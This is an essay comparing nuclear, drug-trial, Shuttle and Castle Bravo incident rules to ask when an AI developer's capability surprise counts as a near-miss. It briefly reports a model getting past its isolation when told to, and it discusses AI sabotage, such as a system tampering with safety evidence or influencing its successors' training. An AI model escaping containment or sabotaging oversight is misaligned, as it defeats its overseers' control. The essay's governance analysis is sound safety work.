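When a model does better than its developer forecast, the developer largely decides what to do next. Nuclear plant operators and companies that run drug trials must follow written rules when a result departs from a prediction. NASA had similar rules for the Space Shuttle, but its managers gradually stopped treating one recurring fault as a departure. The Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954 shows what can happen when people plan around a forecast that is far too low.

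### Core reactivity in nuclear plants

A nuclear reactor runs on a chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. Fresh fuel can sustain a stronger reaction than the plant needs, so operators dissolve boron in the cooling water to absorb neutrons. They generally need less boron as the fuel burns up. For each fuel cycle, engineers calculate how much boron the reactor should need at every stage, and operators compare these predictions with what they measure.

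NRC's *Changes related to Section 3.1.2, Core Reactivity* (2015) gives the standard specification for Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor. Measured reactivity must stay within ±1 percent Δk/k of the predicted value, the same limit as in the standard for other Westinghouse plants. k is the ratio of neutrons in one generation of the chain reaction to neutrons in the previous one, and Δk/k is a fractional change in k. A 1 percent gap corresponds to roughly 100 parts per million of boron. Operators check reactivity after each refuelling, before they bring the reactor to power. Once the fuel has delivered the equivalent of 60 days at full power, they check again after every equivalent of 31 full-power days.

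If the gap exceeds the limit, the operator has seven days to re-evaluate the core design and the safety analysis, determine that the core is fit to keep running, and set any restrictions it needs. An operator who can't do this in time must bring the reactor to at least hot standby within the next six hours.

The limit applies even if nothing in the plant has broken. Engineers' analyses of possible accidents, such as the sudden ejection of a control rod, assume accurate predictions of reactivity. A large gap between predicted and measured reactivity means that those analyses may no longer be valid. The limit covers gaps in both directions, so an operator can't ignore a core that is less reactive than predicted.

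The re-evaluation may show that the operators sampled the boron under conditions that didn't match those assumed in the calculation, much as an AI tester might change the set-up between two tests. In that case they recalculate. If the core has physically changed, they must evaluate the change and correct it if possible. If the calculation was wrong, engineers must revise their models.

The NRC set the 1 percent limit by "engineering judgment". A 1 percent gap is larger than operators expect in normal running and is unlikely to come from measurement error. A good idea of the usual errors was enough for the regulator to choose a workable limit without a full probability distribution.

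Within the first 60 full-power days, operators may also shift the predicted curve to match measurements, provided that the two agree reasonably well. If a large gap appears later, they may shift the curve again only after the re-evaluation finds the core acceptable. If they could shift it at any time, the prediction would follow the measurements and the check would be worthless.

### Conditions that nobody has analysed

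When a reactor exceeds the reactivity limit, the company first does its own analysis. A separate rule, 10 CFR 50.72, covers reports to the government. It appears in eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, as *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*. An operator must notify the NRC within four hours of beginning a shutdown required by the technical specifications. It has eight hours to report that its plant is in "an unanalyzed condition that significantly degrades plant safety". After the first call, it must immediately pass on the results of its evaluations and any information about plant behaviour that it doesn't understand.

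An unanalysed condition resembles an ability that a developer never thought to forecast, but the rule applies only if the condition also significantly reduces safety. NRC's *Event Report Guidelines* (2024) explains why. A plant often has two unrelated safety components out of service at once, for maintenance or because of a minor fault. That exact combination is technically unanalysed, but operators need to report it only if the components work together or if their absence seriously compromises safety.

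The guidelines also describe a plant that had far more damaged fuel than its staff expected. Radioactivity readings suggested that 6 to 12 fuel rods had failed. After the shutdown, inspectors found about 300 rods with holes, spread over 136 of the 157 fuel assemblies. Metal debris from earlier repairs had worn through the cladding. The plant had to report this as serious degradation of a safety barrier because the failures were widespread and exceeded the expected number. At another plant, tests confirmed four leaking fuel assemblies and suggested twelve more. Further tests showed that trapped radioactive material had caused the readings for those twelve, so the plant didn't have to report.

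The eight hours start at discovery. When staff need an evaluation to tell whether a condition is serious, discovery happens when they finish the evaluation. The NRC chose this definition to reduce the number of reports that plants file and then retract. But a slow evaluation postpones the report, and the guidelines' only remedy is that the effort should match the possible danger. An AI developer with the same rule could spend months checking whether a high score was real before it had to report.

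The NRC has also narrowed what nuclear plants must report. During an earlier revision of the rule, NRC staff recommended dropping the duty to report any condition outside a plant's design basis, the set of conditions it was built to withstand, because some of the reports had little safety significance. The present rule doesn't contain that duty. Even for a well-understood technology, the NRC found it too broad to require reports of every departure from the design.

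### Drug trials and the investigator's brochure

A company testing a new drug on people gives the doctors who run the trial an investigator's brochure, which describes the drug and its known risks. The US safety reporting rule for investigational new drugs (INDs), 21 CFR 312.32, bases the decision about which side effects need an urgent report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on this brochure (eCFR, *IND safety reporting*).

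The company must report a suspected adverse reaction if it is serious and unexpected and there is evidence that the drug may have caused it. Serious reactions include death, a hospital stay, lasting incapacity and birth defects, as well as events that need treatment to prevent one of these. A single case can be enough evidence if the event is rare and strongly associated with drugs, such as some liver injuries. If the event is common among such patients anyway, it must occur more often in treated patients than in a comparison group.

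A reaction is unexpected if the brochure doesn't list it, or lists it in a milder or less specific form. If the brochure mentions only hepatitis, the death of liver tissue is unexpected because it is more severe. If it mentions only strokes, a stroke from one particular cause is unexpected because it is more specific. A reaction that the brochure lists only for similar drugs is also unexpected. A company therefore can't avoid reporting a reaction by predicting trouble in general terms.

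The company must also notify the FDA if a serious reaction listed in the brochure occurs more often than the brochure or trial plan stated, by a clinically important amount. In Lanir's terms, this is a situational surprise, while a reaction that nobody had imagined would be a fundamental one.

The company must report to the FDA within 15 calendar days of determining that the information qualifies. If an unexpected reaction is fatal or life-threatening, it must notify the FDA within seven days of first receiving the information. The company must also send its 15-day reports to every investigator testing the drug. Each report must identify earlier reports of similar reactions and analyse the new case in light of them, which makes it harder to dismiss repeated cases with the same excuse.

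For reactions in patients, the rule depends on actual harm. A reaction doesn't count as life-threatening just because a more severe form could have killed the patient, so the rule leaves out some events that the narrow definition of a near-miss would include. But the company must also report laboratory or animal findings that suggest a significant risk to people, such as evidence that the drug causes cancer, even if no patient was hurt and the finding was expected. This part of the rule is the closest match to a dangerous-capability test on an unreleased model.

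In clinical trials, the sponsor decides whether a reaction was unexpected, not the investigators who see it first. WCG, a clinical-trials company, explains that under the rules the FDA clarified in December 2025, investigators must immediately tell the sponsor about all serious adverse events, whether or not they think the drug was responsible. The sponsor then compares the events with the brochure. A report need not be an admission that the drug caused harm, which should make companies less reluctant to file one.

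### How foam strikes became normal

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), NASA called a Space Shuttle problem in-family if the programme had experienced, analysed and understood it before. A problem was out-of-family if it involved performance outside the expected range or had not happened before, which is almost the definition of a capability surprise. NASA could also declare an In-Flight Anomaly, and a named part of the agency then had to resolve the problem, or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew, before the next launch.

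The Space Shuttle's foam-covered external fuel tank was not supposed to shed debris, because the Shuttle's heat-shielding tiles were so fragile that a thumbnail could mark them. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged more than 300 tiles beyond use. Engineers said they would have had difficulty clearing Columbia to fly if they had known how much debris the tank would shed.

But the Shuttle kept returning safely. In 1983 a large piece of foam fell from the left bipod ramp, a foam wedge where the tank joined the Shuttle. NASA declared an anomaly, repaired the tiles and closed the anomaly without correcting the cause of the shedding. After a similar foam loss in 1992, one NASA office called the damage an accepted risk and another said it was not a safety issue. By 1993 the programme was closing foam anomalies as in-family.

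The out-of-family category still worked in some cases. In 1997 Columbia returned with 308 marks from debris, 109 of them more than an inch across. NASA compared this with 71 similar flights, judged it out-of-family and opened an investigation. The investigation found that a new chemical used to make the foam had caused it to start shedding earlier in the launch. But the comparison couldn't show that the usual amount of debris was safe, because debris had damaged the Shuttle on every flight.

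In October 2002 another piece of the left ramp came off and gouged a booster rocket. NASA's photo analysts recommended declaring an anomaly, as the agency had done for every loss of bipod foam it knew about. Managers instead assigned someone to find the cause, and the deadline slipped until after the next two launches. The Board thought that pressure to keep the space station on schedule had influenced the managers.

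At the review before the first of those launches, NASA's safety office estimated a 99 percent chance that no foam would come off the same area. Its calculation included the right-hand ramp, which had never been seen to lose foam, and excluded three known losses from the left one. The Board found seven losses in 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10 percent. Nobody had noticed two of those losses until the Board asked NASA to look. The chance of at least one loss in two launches is about 2 percent if the rate is 1 percent per flight, and 19 percent if the rate is 10 percent.

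The second launch was Columbia's, on 16 January 2003, and foam from the left ramp struck its wing. According to a NASA case study (2013), the strike was out-of-family, and written procedures required NASA's engineers to assess it with the contractor's. But the Los Angeles Times' *Scrutiny on NASA Decision Process* reported that a senior manager, Michael Kostelnik, said the agency was not overly alarmed because the strike was not "out of family" with earlier problems. Engineers and managers may have judged it differently. Managers turned down requests for pictures of the Shuttle in orbit, and Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven people aboard.

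The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this drift the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually redefine an anomaly as normal. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* applies her idea to Columbia and to the Shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986 when hot gas escaped past a rubber seal. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) recounts that NASA and the booster's manufacturer had seen problems with the seals several times before and had come to consider them an acceptable risk. NASA reorganised its safety offices after Challenger, but the Board found that inadequate concern over departures from expected performance had returned by 2003. Investigators choose which warnings to emphasise after they know about the accident, so the danger looks clearer in these accounts than it did to managers who had seen more than a hundred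 Shuttle flights survive debris.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, the designers predicted a yield of roughly five to six megatons, but the bomb released 15. Its fuel was lithium deuteride, in which 40 percent of the lithium was lithium-6. The designers expected the rest, lithium-7, to add little to the yield. But according to The National Interest's *America’s Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon*, neutrons from the explosion turned the lithium-7 into helium and tritium, a form of hydrogen that releases a great deal of energy when it fuses.

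Within hours of the Castle Bravo test, fallout reached inhabited islands. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, report that the authorities had to evacuate three atolls and that about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation. The test was the only American nuclear test that caused immediate harm to civilians. The yield was only one cause, and Kunkle and Ristvet also examine the winds, the fallout predictions and the size of the danger area. According to The National Interest, weather forecasters had expected high-altitude winds to carry the fallout away.

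The yield was 2.5 times the upper end of the forecast because one assumption about the fuel was wrong. Asking more experts would not have helped if they had all made the same assumption. Precautions that are sufficient for the forecast can fail suddenly when the result is much larger. People who lived outside the danger area had no reason to prepare for fallout, and they learned about the error when the fallout reached them.

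### Comparing the cases

| Case | Prediction | What triggers action | Deadline | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core reactivity | Boron needed over the fuel cycle | A gap of more than 1% Δk/k, in either direction | 7 days, then 6 hours to leave power operation | A new analysis, or shutdown |
| Unanalysed condition | Conditions covered by the plant's safety analysis | An unanalysed condition that significantly degrades safety | 8 hours from discovery | Notice to the NRC, then updates |
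| Drug trials | Side effects listed in the brochure, and their rates | A serious and unexpected reaction, or an important rise in the rate of a serious one | 15 days, or 7 if an unexpected reaction is fatal or life-threatening | Report to the FDA, and comparison with similar cases |
| Space Shuttle | Performance seen on earlier flights | Declaration of an In-Flight Anomaly | Before the next launch | A fix, or proof that there is no threat |
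| Castle Bravo | 5 to 6 megatons | No reporting rule: the bomb released 15 | Fallout arrived within hours | Emergency evacuation |

The reactivity rule gives the strongest support for treating a capability surprise as a safety event, because a wrong prediction alone requires operators to act. Engineers rely on the prediction to judge whether the plant is safe, much as an AI developer relies on its forecasts to decide how soon to build safeguards. But the operator's first duty is to investigate, not to report. The reporting rules for reactors and drugs also require a serious effect or a sign of significant risk, so they are weak precedents for reporting every surprise to a regulator.

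Reactor physics is also far better tested than AI forecasting. The NRC specification relies on computer codes checked against test results and data from working plants. A standard for reactor start-up tests, described by GlobalSpec, assumes that the core will behave within the range of the historical record. Developers of leading AI models are usually trying to go beyond the range of past results. Even a favourable backtest of their forecasting methods left errors of around 10 percent, so a limit of 1 percent would trigger an alarm at almost every test.

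Pretraining loss is the exception because, like reactivity, it's a single number that staff can predict from a well-fitted curve and measure throughout a run. A developer could adopt a rule similar to the reactor rule, with a fixed limit on the gap between predicted and measured loss and a deadline for explaining any larger gap. This rule would still miss abilities that come from post-training or inference compute.

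The drug rule depends on a written reference document, the brochure, and an AI developer may not have an equivalent. The dates the EU Code asks for are too general to serve as one. A developer could write its own brochure, listing the abilities it expects in the next model and the expected score on a named test for each. Under the drug rule's standard of specificity, an entry for "better cybersecurity skills" would not cover a model that can break into an operating system unaided.

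Such a document would be harder to write than a drug brochure. Doctors share a medical vocabulary and can usually agree on whether a patient has hepatitis. AI developers have no comparable list of abilities, and a model's score can change with the tools and number of attempts it is given. Drug companies can also compare treated patients with a control group, whereas an AI developer has to rerun its tests to find out whether a fault explains the score.

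The Shuttle case transfers more easily because the drift came from how people responded to repeated surprises, not from the physics of foam. The model in the opening example solved 124 exercises, when the staff had forecast 45 to 85 and the company's threshold was 100. After that mistake, the staff might reasonably forecast 60 to 160 for the next model. If the next model also solves 124, the result is no longer a surprise, but that model is just as dangerous as the last one.

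Forecasters should revise their ranges as they learn, but the developer also needs a separate record of what its safeguards assume, for example that no model in use can solve more than 100 exercises. It should change that assumption only after a new safety analysis. Similarly, under the reactor rule, if a measurement differs greatly from the prediction, operators must re-evaluate the core before they can adjust the prediction. NASA had a process for updating a hazard analysis when it changed a design, but not after an anomaly.

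The comparison with Castle Bravo is looser. A bomb releases its yield all at once, while a developer can usually test a model on isolated machines and stop before giving others access. That advantage depends on the isolation holding, and Claude Mythos Preview got past its isolation when researchers told it to try. A developer that chooses its containment before it knows a model's score should therefore plan for a result well above its forecast, as the Bravo planners needed to do for the bomb's yield.

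## Whether a capability surprise is a near-miss

Reactor operators must act on a wrong prediction even when nothing has broken, because their safety analysis depends on that prediction. The argument for treating a capability surprise as a near-miss applies the same reasoning to AI developers:

1. Developers rely on forecasts when they choose security, tests and internal access for a model they have not yet measured.
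2. A capability surprise shows that such a forecast was wrong in the unsafe direction.
3. Near-miss reporting exists to catch the failure, without harm, of something that people relied on for safety.

So a capability surprise is a near-miss.

Even if all three premises are true, this conclusion is too broad. The argument works only when a result exceeds a forecast that somebody used to make a safety decision. Suppose a model translates poetry far better than its developer predicted. The forecast failed, but nobody had based a security measure on it, so nothing that people relied on for safety has failed.

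### Do developers rely on forecasts?

A developer could reply that it relies on tests rather than forecasts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which the company replaced in February 2026, supports this view. Anthropic wrote that it could not anticipate what safeguards would suit models far beyond the current frontier, so it would measure its models regularly and adjust. If it could not show that a model was well below a capability threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold. When a developer waits for test results before making decisions, a wrong forecast does little harm.

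But the developer has to choose when to test, and has to protect the model in the meantime. Under the same policy, Anthropic began with a quick assessment and moved to a comprehensive one only if the model was notably more capable than the last one it had assessed comprehensively. The trigger was either a gain on automated tests in risky domains worth at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. If neither applied, no further testing was necessary, although the officer in charge of the policy could still order it.

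Anthropic used a six-month rule to account for improvements in elicitation because it had no metric for their effect. The rule therefore relied on an unstated forecast that a few months of better elicitation would not take a model from well below a threshold to above it. The comprehensive assessment relied on a similar assumption. It tested whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", so its conclusion would no longer hold after such an advance.

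Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes an expected rate of progress in one of its thresholds, so Anthropic needs some idea of that rate to apply the test. Its models can cross the threshold for automated research if AI progress doubles in pace and automation plausibly explains much of the change. The pace must double relative to both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. In the policy's example, compute triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which is equivalent to nine times the compute. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, which is equivalent to 9 × 9 = 81 times the compute.

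Developers thus rely on forecasts for decisions they make before they have test results, such as how to secure the model's parameters during training, how to isolate the machines for the first hacking test, and when to run the next full assessment. They rely on forecasts least when deciding whether to release a model they have already tested, but even then they have to guess what users with better tools will get it to do.

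### Was the forecast wrong?

Almost any result is consistent with a vague forecast. Stating probabilities removes the vagueness, but a single result still can't strictly refute the forecast. If the staff gave a 5 percent chance that the model would solve more than 85 exercises and it solves 124, the result is one they said was possible.

Similarly, engineers might build a wall to hold back floods up to the level that has a 1 percent chance of being exceeded each year. If a higher flood comes the next spring, the wall was too low, even though their forecast may have been good. Safety depends on whether the result was outside the range the developer had prepared for, so the second premise should claim only that it was, and leave open whether the staff forecast badly.

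This change also helps with vague forecasts. A company that opens a new model to all its staff, with the same monitoring as the last one, has assumed that the new model isn't much more dangerous, whatever it wrote in its forecast. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) analyzes AI with an engineering method for finding unsafe decisions in complex systems. It uses the term "process model" for the internal picture that a controller (a person, team or computer program) has of the system it controls. Every developer has such a picture of its next model, and a written forecast is the part that other people can check.

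When an assumption was never written down, an investigator who already knows the model's score can easily read one into the record. It is safer to start from decisions that left evidence, such as when staff got access and which security settings were in force that day.

The "unsafe direction" is also clearer for some abilities than for others. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect better defences to offset a model that helps people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. For cyber operations, it thought defenders' use of similar abilities might make stricter safeguards unnecessary. Defenders gain from a model that finds security flaws only if they can fix the flaws before attackers get a similar model, and a developer that didn't expect the ability has had no time to arrange that head start.

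### Is a failed forecast the kind of failure that near-miss reporting is for?

A dangerous ability found in testing can be a near-miss even if the safeguards worked, just as there can be a fire even if the smoke alarm worked. The developer can say that the test did its job by finding the ability. But nuclear operators have to report when certain safety systems activate, even if the systems work as intended.

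The same record can also support opposite conclusions. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) mentions Scott Sagan's collection of near-misses with nuclear weapons. Readers could conclude from it that the world was lucky or that the weapons were well defended, and both groups would have the same reason to want the records.

Leveson and her colleagues also show that an accident can happen when every part works. The Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft, crashed because its software shut the engines down too early. Its landing legs had produced spurious signals as they unfolded, which was expected, and the software treated the signals as a touchdown, as its engineers had been told it should. Similarly, a model can do what its developer trained it to do, and the test software can run perfectly, while the people choosing the safeguards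 are wrong about what the model can do.

A harder objection is that no chain of events was interrupted. The STPA paper defines a near-miss as an undesired, unacceptable and unplanned event that caused no loss but could have done so under different conditions. A high score fits this definition badly because the developer usually wanted a more capable model, and nothing almost happened when the model got the score, since it already had the ability before the test.

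The reply is that the undesired event was the period in which the model was more capable than its safeguards were designed for. That period began when the model gained the new ability and ended when the developer strengthened the safeguards. Nobody planned it, and under different conditions it could have led to a loss, because a thief, a careless employee or the model itself could have used the ability to do harm. If there was no such period, the objection succeeds, and the surprise was not a near-miss.

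The last objection is that the definition would make ordinary research reportable. Researchers often get unexpected results, and a developer with 40 forecasts per model will usually have at least one result above its range by chance. The AI Incident Database faced a much milder version of this problem. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) reports that two years after its launch, the database had a backlog of submissions that described a risk of harm but no harm or near harm. The paper proposed a separate tier for them, called issues.

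A wide definition can still be precise. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* argues that other security-critical industries have definitions that include events without harm but give clear criteria for what counts. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, requires reports of some system malfunctions that hurt nobody. Counting only surprises that involve exposure would be a similarly clear criterion, and it would exclude the poetry result and most research.

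The answer also depends on the purpose of the reports. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites Basel II, a set of international banking rules that uses near-miss data in risk management, and Annex 13 of the international civil aviation rules, which requires investigators to examine near-misses without assigning blame. A failed forecast would help people who, like the banks, want data on how well their controls work. It would be less useful to an investigator who needs an event to reconstruct, unless there was a period of exposure.

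### Two labs, one prediction

Suppose two labs train identical models, and each model solves 124 of the 200 security exercises. One lab had forecast 60 and the other 120. The models are equally dangerous, so both labs would report the same capabilities. But only the first lab has learned that it misjudged its model, so a report of a surprise is about the lab's knowledge of its model.

Accurately predicting a score protects people only if the lab acts on the prediction. The two labs' forecasts and safeguards can combine in four ways.

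| | Safeguards strong enough for a score of 124 | Safeguards built for a score of about 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecast 120** | No surprise and no exposure | No surprise, but the lab knowingly left its model exposed |
| **Forecast 60** | A surprise without exposure | A surprise with exposure |

The lab that forecast 120 and did nothing about it has a model that is just as easy to steal or misuse as the surprised lab's. A rule triggered only by surprise would not cover it, although its conduct was arguably worse because it knew. Covering it requires a rule that compares a model's ability with its safeguards. The lab that forecast 60 but had strong safeguards, perhaps out of general caution, should revise its forecasting, though its model put nobody at unusual risk.

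### A lab that makes no forecasts

If a surprise has to contradict a written forecast, a lab that never writes forecasts can never have one. If a surprise can also be a result that nobody thought to forecast, every result that lab gets is a surprise. Neither definition makes sense, because the lab could understand its models well or badly.

A lab without a formal forecast can still have a near-miss, because its decisions rest on assumptions. If its safeguards are adequate for a model that solves up to 100 exercises, the lab is assuming that its model won't solve more, and a score of 124 would contradict that. But a score of 95 would not, even if the staff had privately expected 50, so the lab would get no warning that its models were improving faster than it thought.

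A written forecast is evidence of what a lab believed, and without one, the lab's beliefs are harder to check. The reactor rule avoids this problem because engineers must produce the predicted curve before operators can compare it with their measurements. A rule about capability surprises would also have to require forecasts, or a lab could avoid reporting by not forecasting.

### Before anyone used it, or a month later

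In the last case, the lab forecasts a score of 60 and the model scores 124, but the timing of the test varies. The lab might test the model on isolated machines before anyone uses it. Or it might give the model to its staff, with safeguards suited to a score of 60, and test it a month later. The model and the forecast error are the same in both versions.

Because staff used the system for a month, the lab has to find out whether anything went wrong as well as correct its forecast. Anthropic's 2026 policy describes the risk of sabotage by AI systems, which Anthropic considers most relevant in the near term to systems that AI companies use extensively themselves. Such a system could affect how the developer trains its successors, or tamper with the evidence people use to judge whether it is safe. Anthropic says it intends to keep central logs of all critical AI development work, which would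 make it possible to investigate.

The chance of harm also grows with the length of exposure. If the chance of serious harm is, say, 1 in 10,000 each day and the days are independent, the chance over a month is about 0.3 percent, nearly thirty times the daily risk. A report should therefore give the dates the exposure began and ended.

There may have been exposure even if the company tested the model before anyone used it. The parameters may have been on the company's ordinary servers for three weeks before the test, with security chosen for a much weaker model, and somebody could have stolen them.

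The three cases suggest that whether a result is a surprise depends on what the organisation knew, while the danger depends on the model and its safeguards. Calling a surprise a near-miss means that the organisation's mistake left people less protected than the organisation thought.

### Hazard, anomaly, precursor or research finding

If a surprise isn't a near-miss, it still has to be called something, and the name affects what the developer does next.

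According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), the OECD defines an AI hazard as something that could plausibly lead to an AI incident, which requires actual harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) distinguishes a hazard, a potential source of harm, from a hazardous event, which can cause harm. A model that can break into well-defended networks is a hazard as soon as it has that ability, whether or not anyone predicted it, so both labs in the first thought experiment would have to list it. The developer would then have to control the hazard for as long as the model existed, and might warn others. Nvidia's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, provides for telling other developers about identified hazards through a security bulletin when the risk is severe. But listing the hazard wouldn't explain why the staff failed to expect it. *Clear,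 Compelling Arguments* also says it is currently unclear which hazardous events a developer should identify in a leading AI system.

An anomaly is a departure from expectations in either direction. The term suits a surprising score well because it doesn't imply harm and it covers suspiciously low scores too. In practice, an anomaly calls for an internal investigation before work continues, as NASA's rules required between Shuttle flights. However, the people who open the investigation can also close it with a convenient explanation.

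Calling a capability surprise a precursor implies that such surprises tend to come before accidents. Railway managers could compare the number of signals passed at red with the number of collisions, but nobody yet has comparable data on capability surprises and AI accidents to support the claim. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a governance index, has one indicator for whether official reporting covers "near misses, hazardous situations or precursors of major risks". A country can satisfy it with any of the three, although only precursors require a record of past accidents to identify.

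A developer that treats the surprise as a research finding can publish it whenever it likes, or keep it secret for commercial reasons. This is the least burdensome option and would be the right one for the poetry result. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes two international standards that help explain the choice. ISO 31000 defines risk broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including opportunities. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. An unexpected ability in mathematics would belong in a risk register based on ISO 31000, but would enter a safety register based on Guide 51 only if somebody could explain how it might hurt people.

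| Classification | What it claims | What the developer would do | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The model could plausibly cause harm | Control the ability for as long as the model exists | Why nobody expected it |
| Anomaly | The result departed from expectations | Investigate and explain it before continuing | Whether anyone was at risk |
| Precursor | Results like this tend to come before accidents | Count them and watch the trend | A single serious case |
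| Research finding | The result is new | Publish it or keep it private | Any need to act quickly |
| Near-miss | Safeguards were too weak for a time, but no harm followed | Look for hidden harm, strengthen the safeguards and correct the assumption | Surprises without exposure |

One event can fall under several of these categories. If the staff used the 124-exercise model for a month, the score was an anomaly, the model's ability was a hazard, and the month of use was a near-miss. A company with only one reporting form would lose some of that information.

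### What high-reliability theory adds

Some researchers who study organisations would want developers to pay attention to surprises whether or not they are called near-misses. High-reliability theory began with studies of aircraft carriers, electrical power plants and an air traffic control centre, where serious failures were possible but rare. *Managing the Unexpected* (Weick and Sutcliffe, 2015) describes the members of such organisations as preoccupied with failure, reluctant to simplify, attentive to day-to-day operations, prepared to recover from errors, and willing to defer to whoever has the most expertise. Being preoccupied with failure includes taking one's own surprise seriously.

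Weick and Sutcliffe argue that people can either normalise an unexpected event, by explaining it as something familiar, or "anomalize" it, by paying attention to what is strange about it. Signs of trouble become easier to notice over time but harder to act on.

The main example is Washington Mutual, an American bank that failed in September 2008. In 2003 its compliance staff reviewed 270 loans from a high-risk lender it had bought, and found 40 percent of them unacceptable because of a critical error. The bank kept expanding that kind of lending. When a risk officer warned the chief executive that a regulator was about to downgrade the bank, he answered, "I don't like to hear bad news." In June 2006 house prices fell year on year for the first time in 11 years, and a year later the bank's bad loans had risen by 45 percent.

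The loan review resembles a capability test because staff took a sample and got a result that should have changed what the bank believed about its business. As with the accident histories of other industries, we are judging this case in hindsight, and we don't know how many banks had bad samples and survived. But the point about timing applies well to AI. A developer that finds an unexpected hacking ability before release can restrict access the same day, but it can't get the parameters back if somebody has already stolen them.

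In a short article with the same title, Weick and Sutcliffe warn managers against normalising an unexpected event to preserve an expectation. They also think detailed plans can discourage people from seeing each event as unique. Forecasts carry the same risk, because staff who predicted a score of 60 may be quick to blame the test when the model scores 124. *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a handout on the same five habits, says reliable organisations worry that the limits of their foresight may amplify errors in their analysis. *Review-Managing the Unexpected* (2018) contrasts this attitude with NASA's, whose reviewers took minor failures in flight as evidence that the system was working as designed. A high-reliability organisation would have used the same data to ask how to avoid even a minor failure next time.

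### The critics of high-reliability theory

Hopkins (2014), in *Issues in safety science*, objects that nobody can identify real high-reliability organisations with which to test the theory of why they perform so well. Leveson and her colleagues add that studying organisations chosen for their good safety records doesn't show that their habits caused those records. *High reliability organizations* (2019) suggests that observers could judge organisations on the five habits before a serious failure occurs, which would be a fairer test. *Revisiting high-reliability organizing* (2018) accepts that the research identifies useful patterns of communication, but argues that the research simplifies the processes that undermine its recommendations.

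Other criticisms by Leveson and her colleagues are more damaging when applied to AI. The organisations in the original studies used stable technology that they understood almost completely. Air traffic control had hardly changed in 30 years, and aircraft carriers had seen only a few major changes in almost 75. AI developers change their technology with every model and often can't explain why a model has an ability. The original researchers also studied carriers in peacetime, when commanders could cancel flights in bad weather with few consequences. An AI company that delays a model may lose customers to a competitor.

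A surprise is weaker evidence that an organisation has a deeper problem in a fast-changing field than in a mature industry. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an organisation seriously misunderstands its system, and that such a misunderstanding would produce a surprise half the time. In a mature industry, where an organisation that understands its system is surprised only 1 percent of the time, a surprise raises the chance of a misunderstanding to about 85 percent. If an AI developer that understands its system as well as anyone could would still be surprised 30 percent of the time, a surprise raises that chance to only about 16 percent.

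But the weaker evidence doesn't make the model less dangerous. If a model has an ability of 124 and its safeguards were built for 60, people are just as exposed whether the forecast was wrong because of poor management or because the prediction was hard. So developers have good reason to act on surprises even if they accept the critics' case.

Leveson and her colleagues also explain that aircraft carriers could safely let even the lowest-ranking sailor stop a landing, because calling it off almost always left the aircraft in a safe state. A developer could similarly let any tester suspend access to a model after a surprising score, since pausing is usually the safe choice, but people with a wider view would need to decide whether to restore it.

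### The version that survives

Some capability surprises are near-misses, but not all. A surprise can reasonably be counted as one if the developer chose safeguards assuming the model was less capable, and those safeguards left a period when someone could have stolen or misused the model, or the model itself could have done harm.

On this version, whether the score of 124 in the opening example was a near-miss depends on how well the company had already protected the model. If the company had secured the parameters well enough for a model that strong, and only a few testers had access to the model, the result was an anomaly and the staff should investigate it as one. If copies of the parameters had been on ordinary servers for weeks, the company had a near-miss, even though it ran the test on isolated machines.

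Most capability surprises are near-misses only in the wide sense, in which the failure of a safeguard or assumption is enough, because no harm was about to happen. But if investigators found that the model had tried to break into another system and had failed only because that system happened to be offline, the event would be a near-miss in the narrow sense too.

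## Which surprises to report, and what present rules require

A developer that wants to record capability surprises needs a rule that staff can apply on the day a score arrives, before they know what caused the surprise or whether it put anyone at risk. Staff could report any result outside the forecast interval, or only surprises in a dangerous domain such as hacking. They could also limit reports to surprises that weaken a claim in the model's safety case, or to those that would have changed a decision the developer had made. The best choice depends partly on who will read the report, because an entry in a company's own log is much less burdensome than a notice to a government.

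### Four possible rules

Under the interval rule, staff report any score that falls above or below the range they wrote down in their forecast. This takes almost no judgement, and an auditor who has the forecasts and scores can check that staff reported every such result. But a developer with dozens of forecasts must expect some false alarms, and the rule gives forecasters a reason to write wide ranges. It also can't catch an ability that nobody forecast.

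The domain rule limits reporting to surprises in fields where a model could do serious harm. Suppose a developer makes 40 independent forecasts with well-calibrated 90 percent intervals, and 8 of them are in such fields. On average, 0.4 results per model should then exceed the upper bound by chance, instead of two, and the probability of at least one falls from 87 to 34 percent.

It is hard to decide which fields belong on the list, and OpenAI alone has two lists. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules, covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its Preparedness Framework has three categories, and manipulation isn't one of them. An unexpected gain in a model's power to manipulate people would therefore be in a dangerous domain under the first document but not the second.

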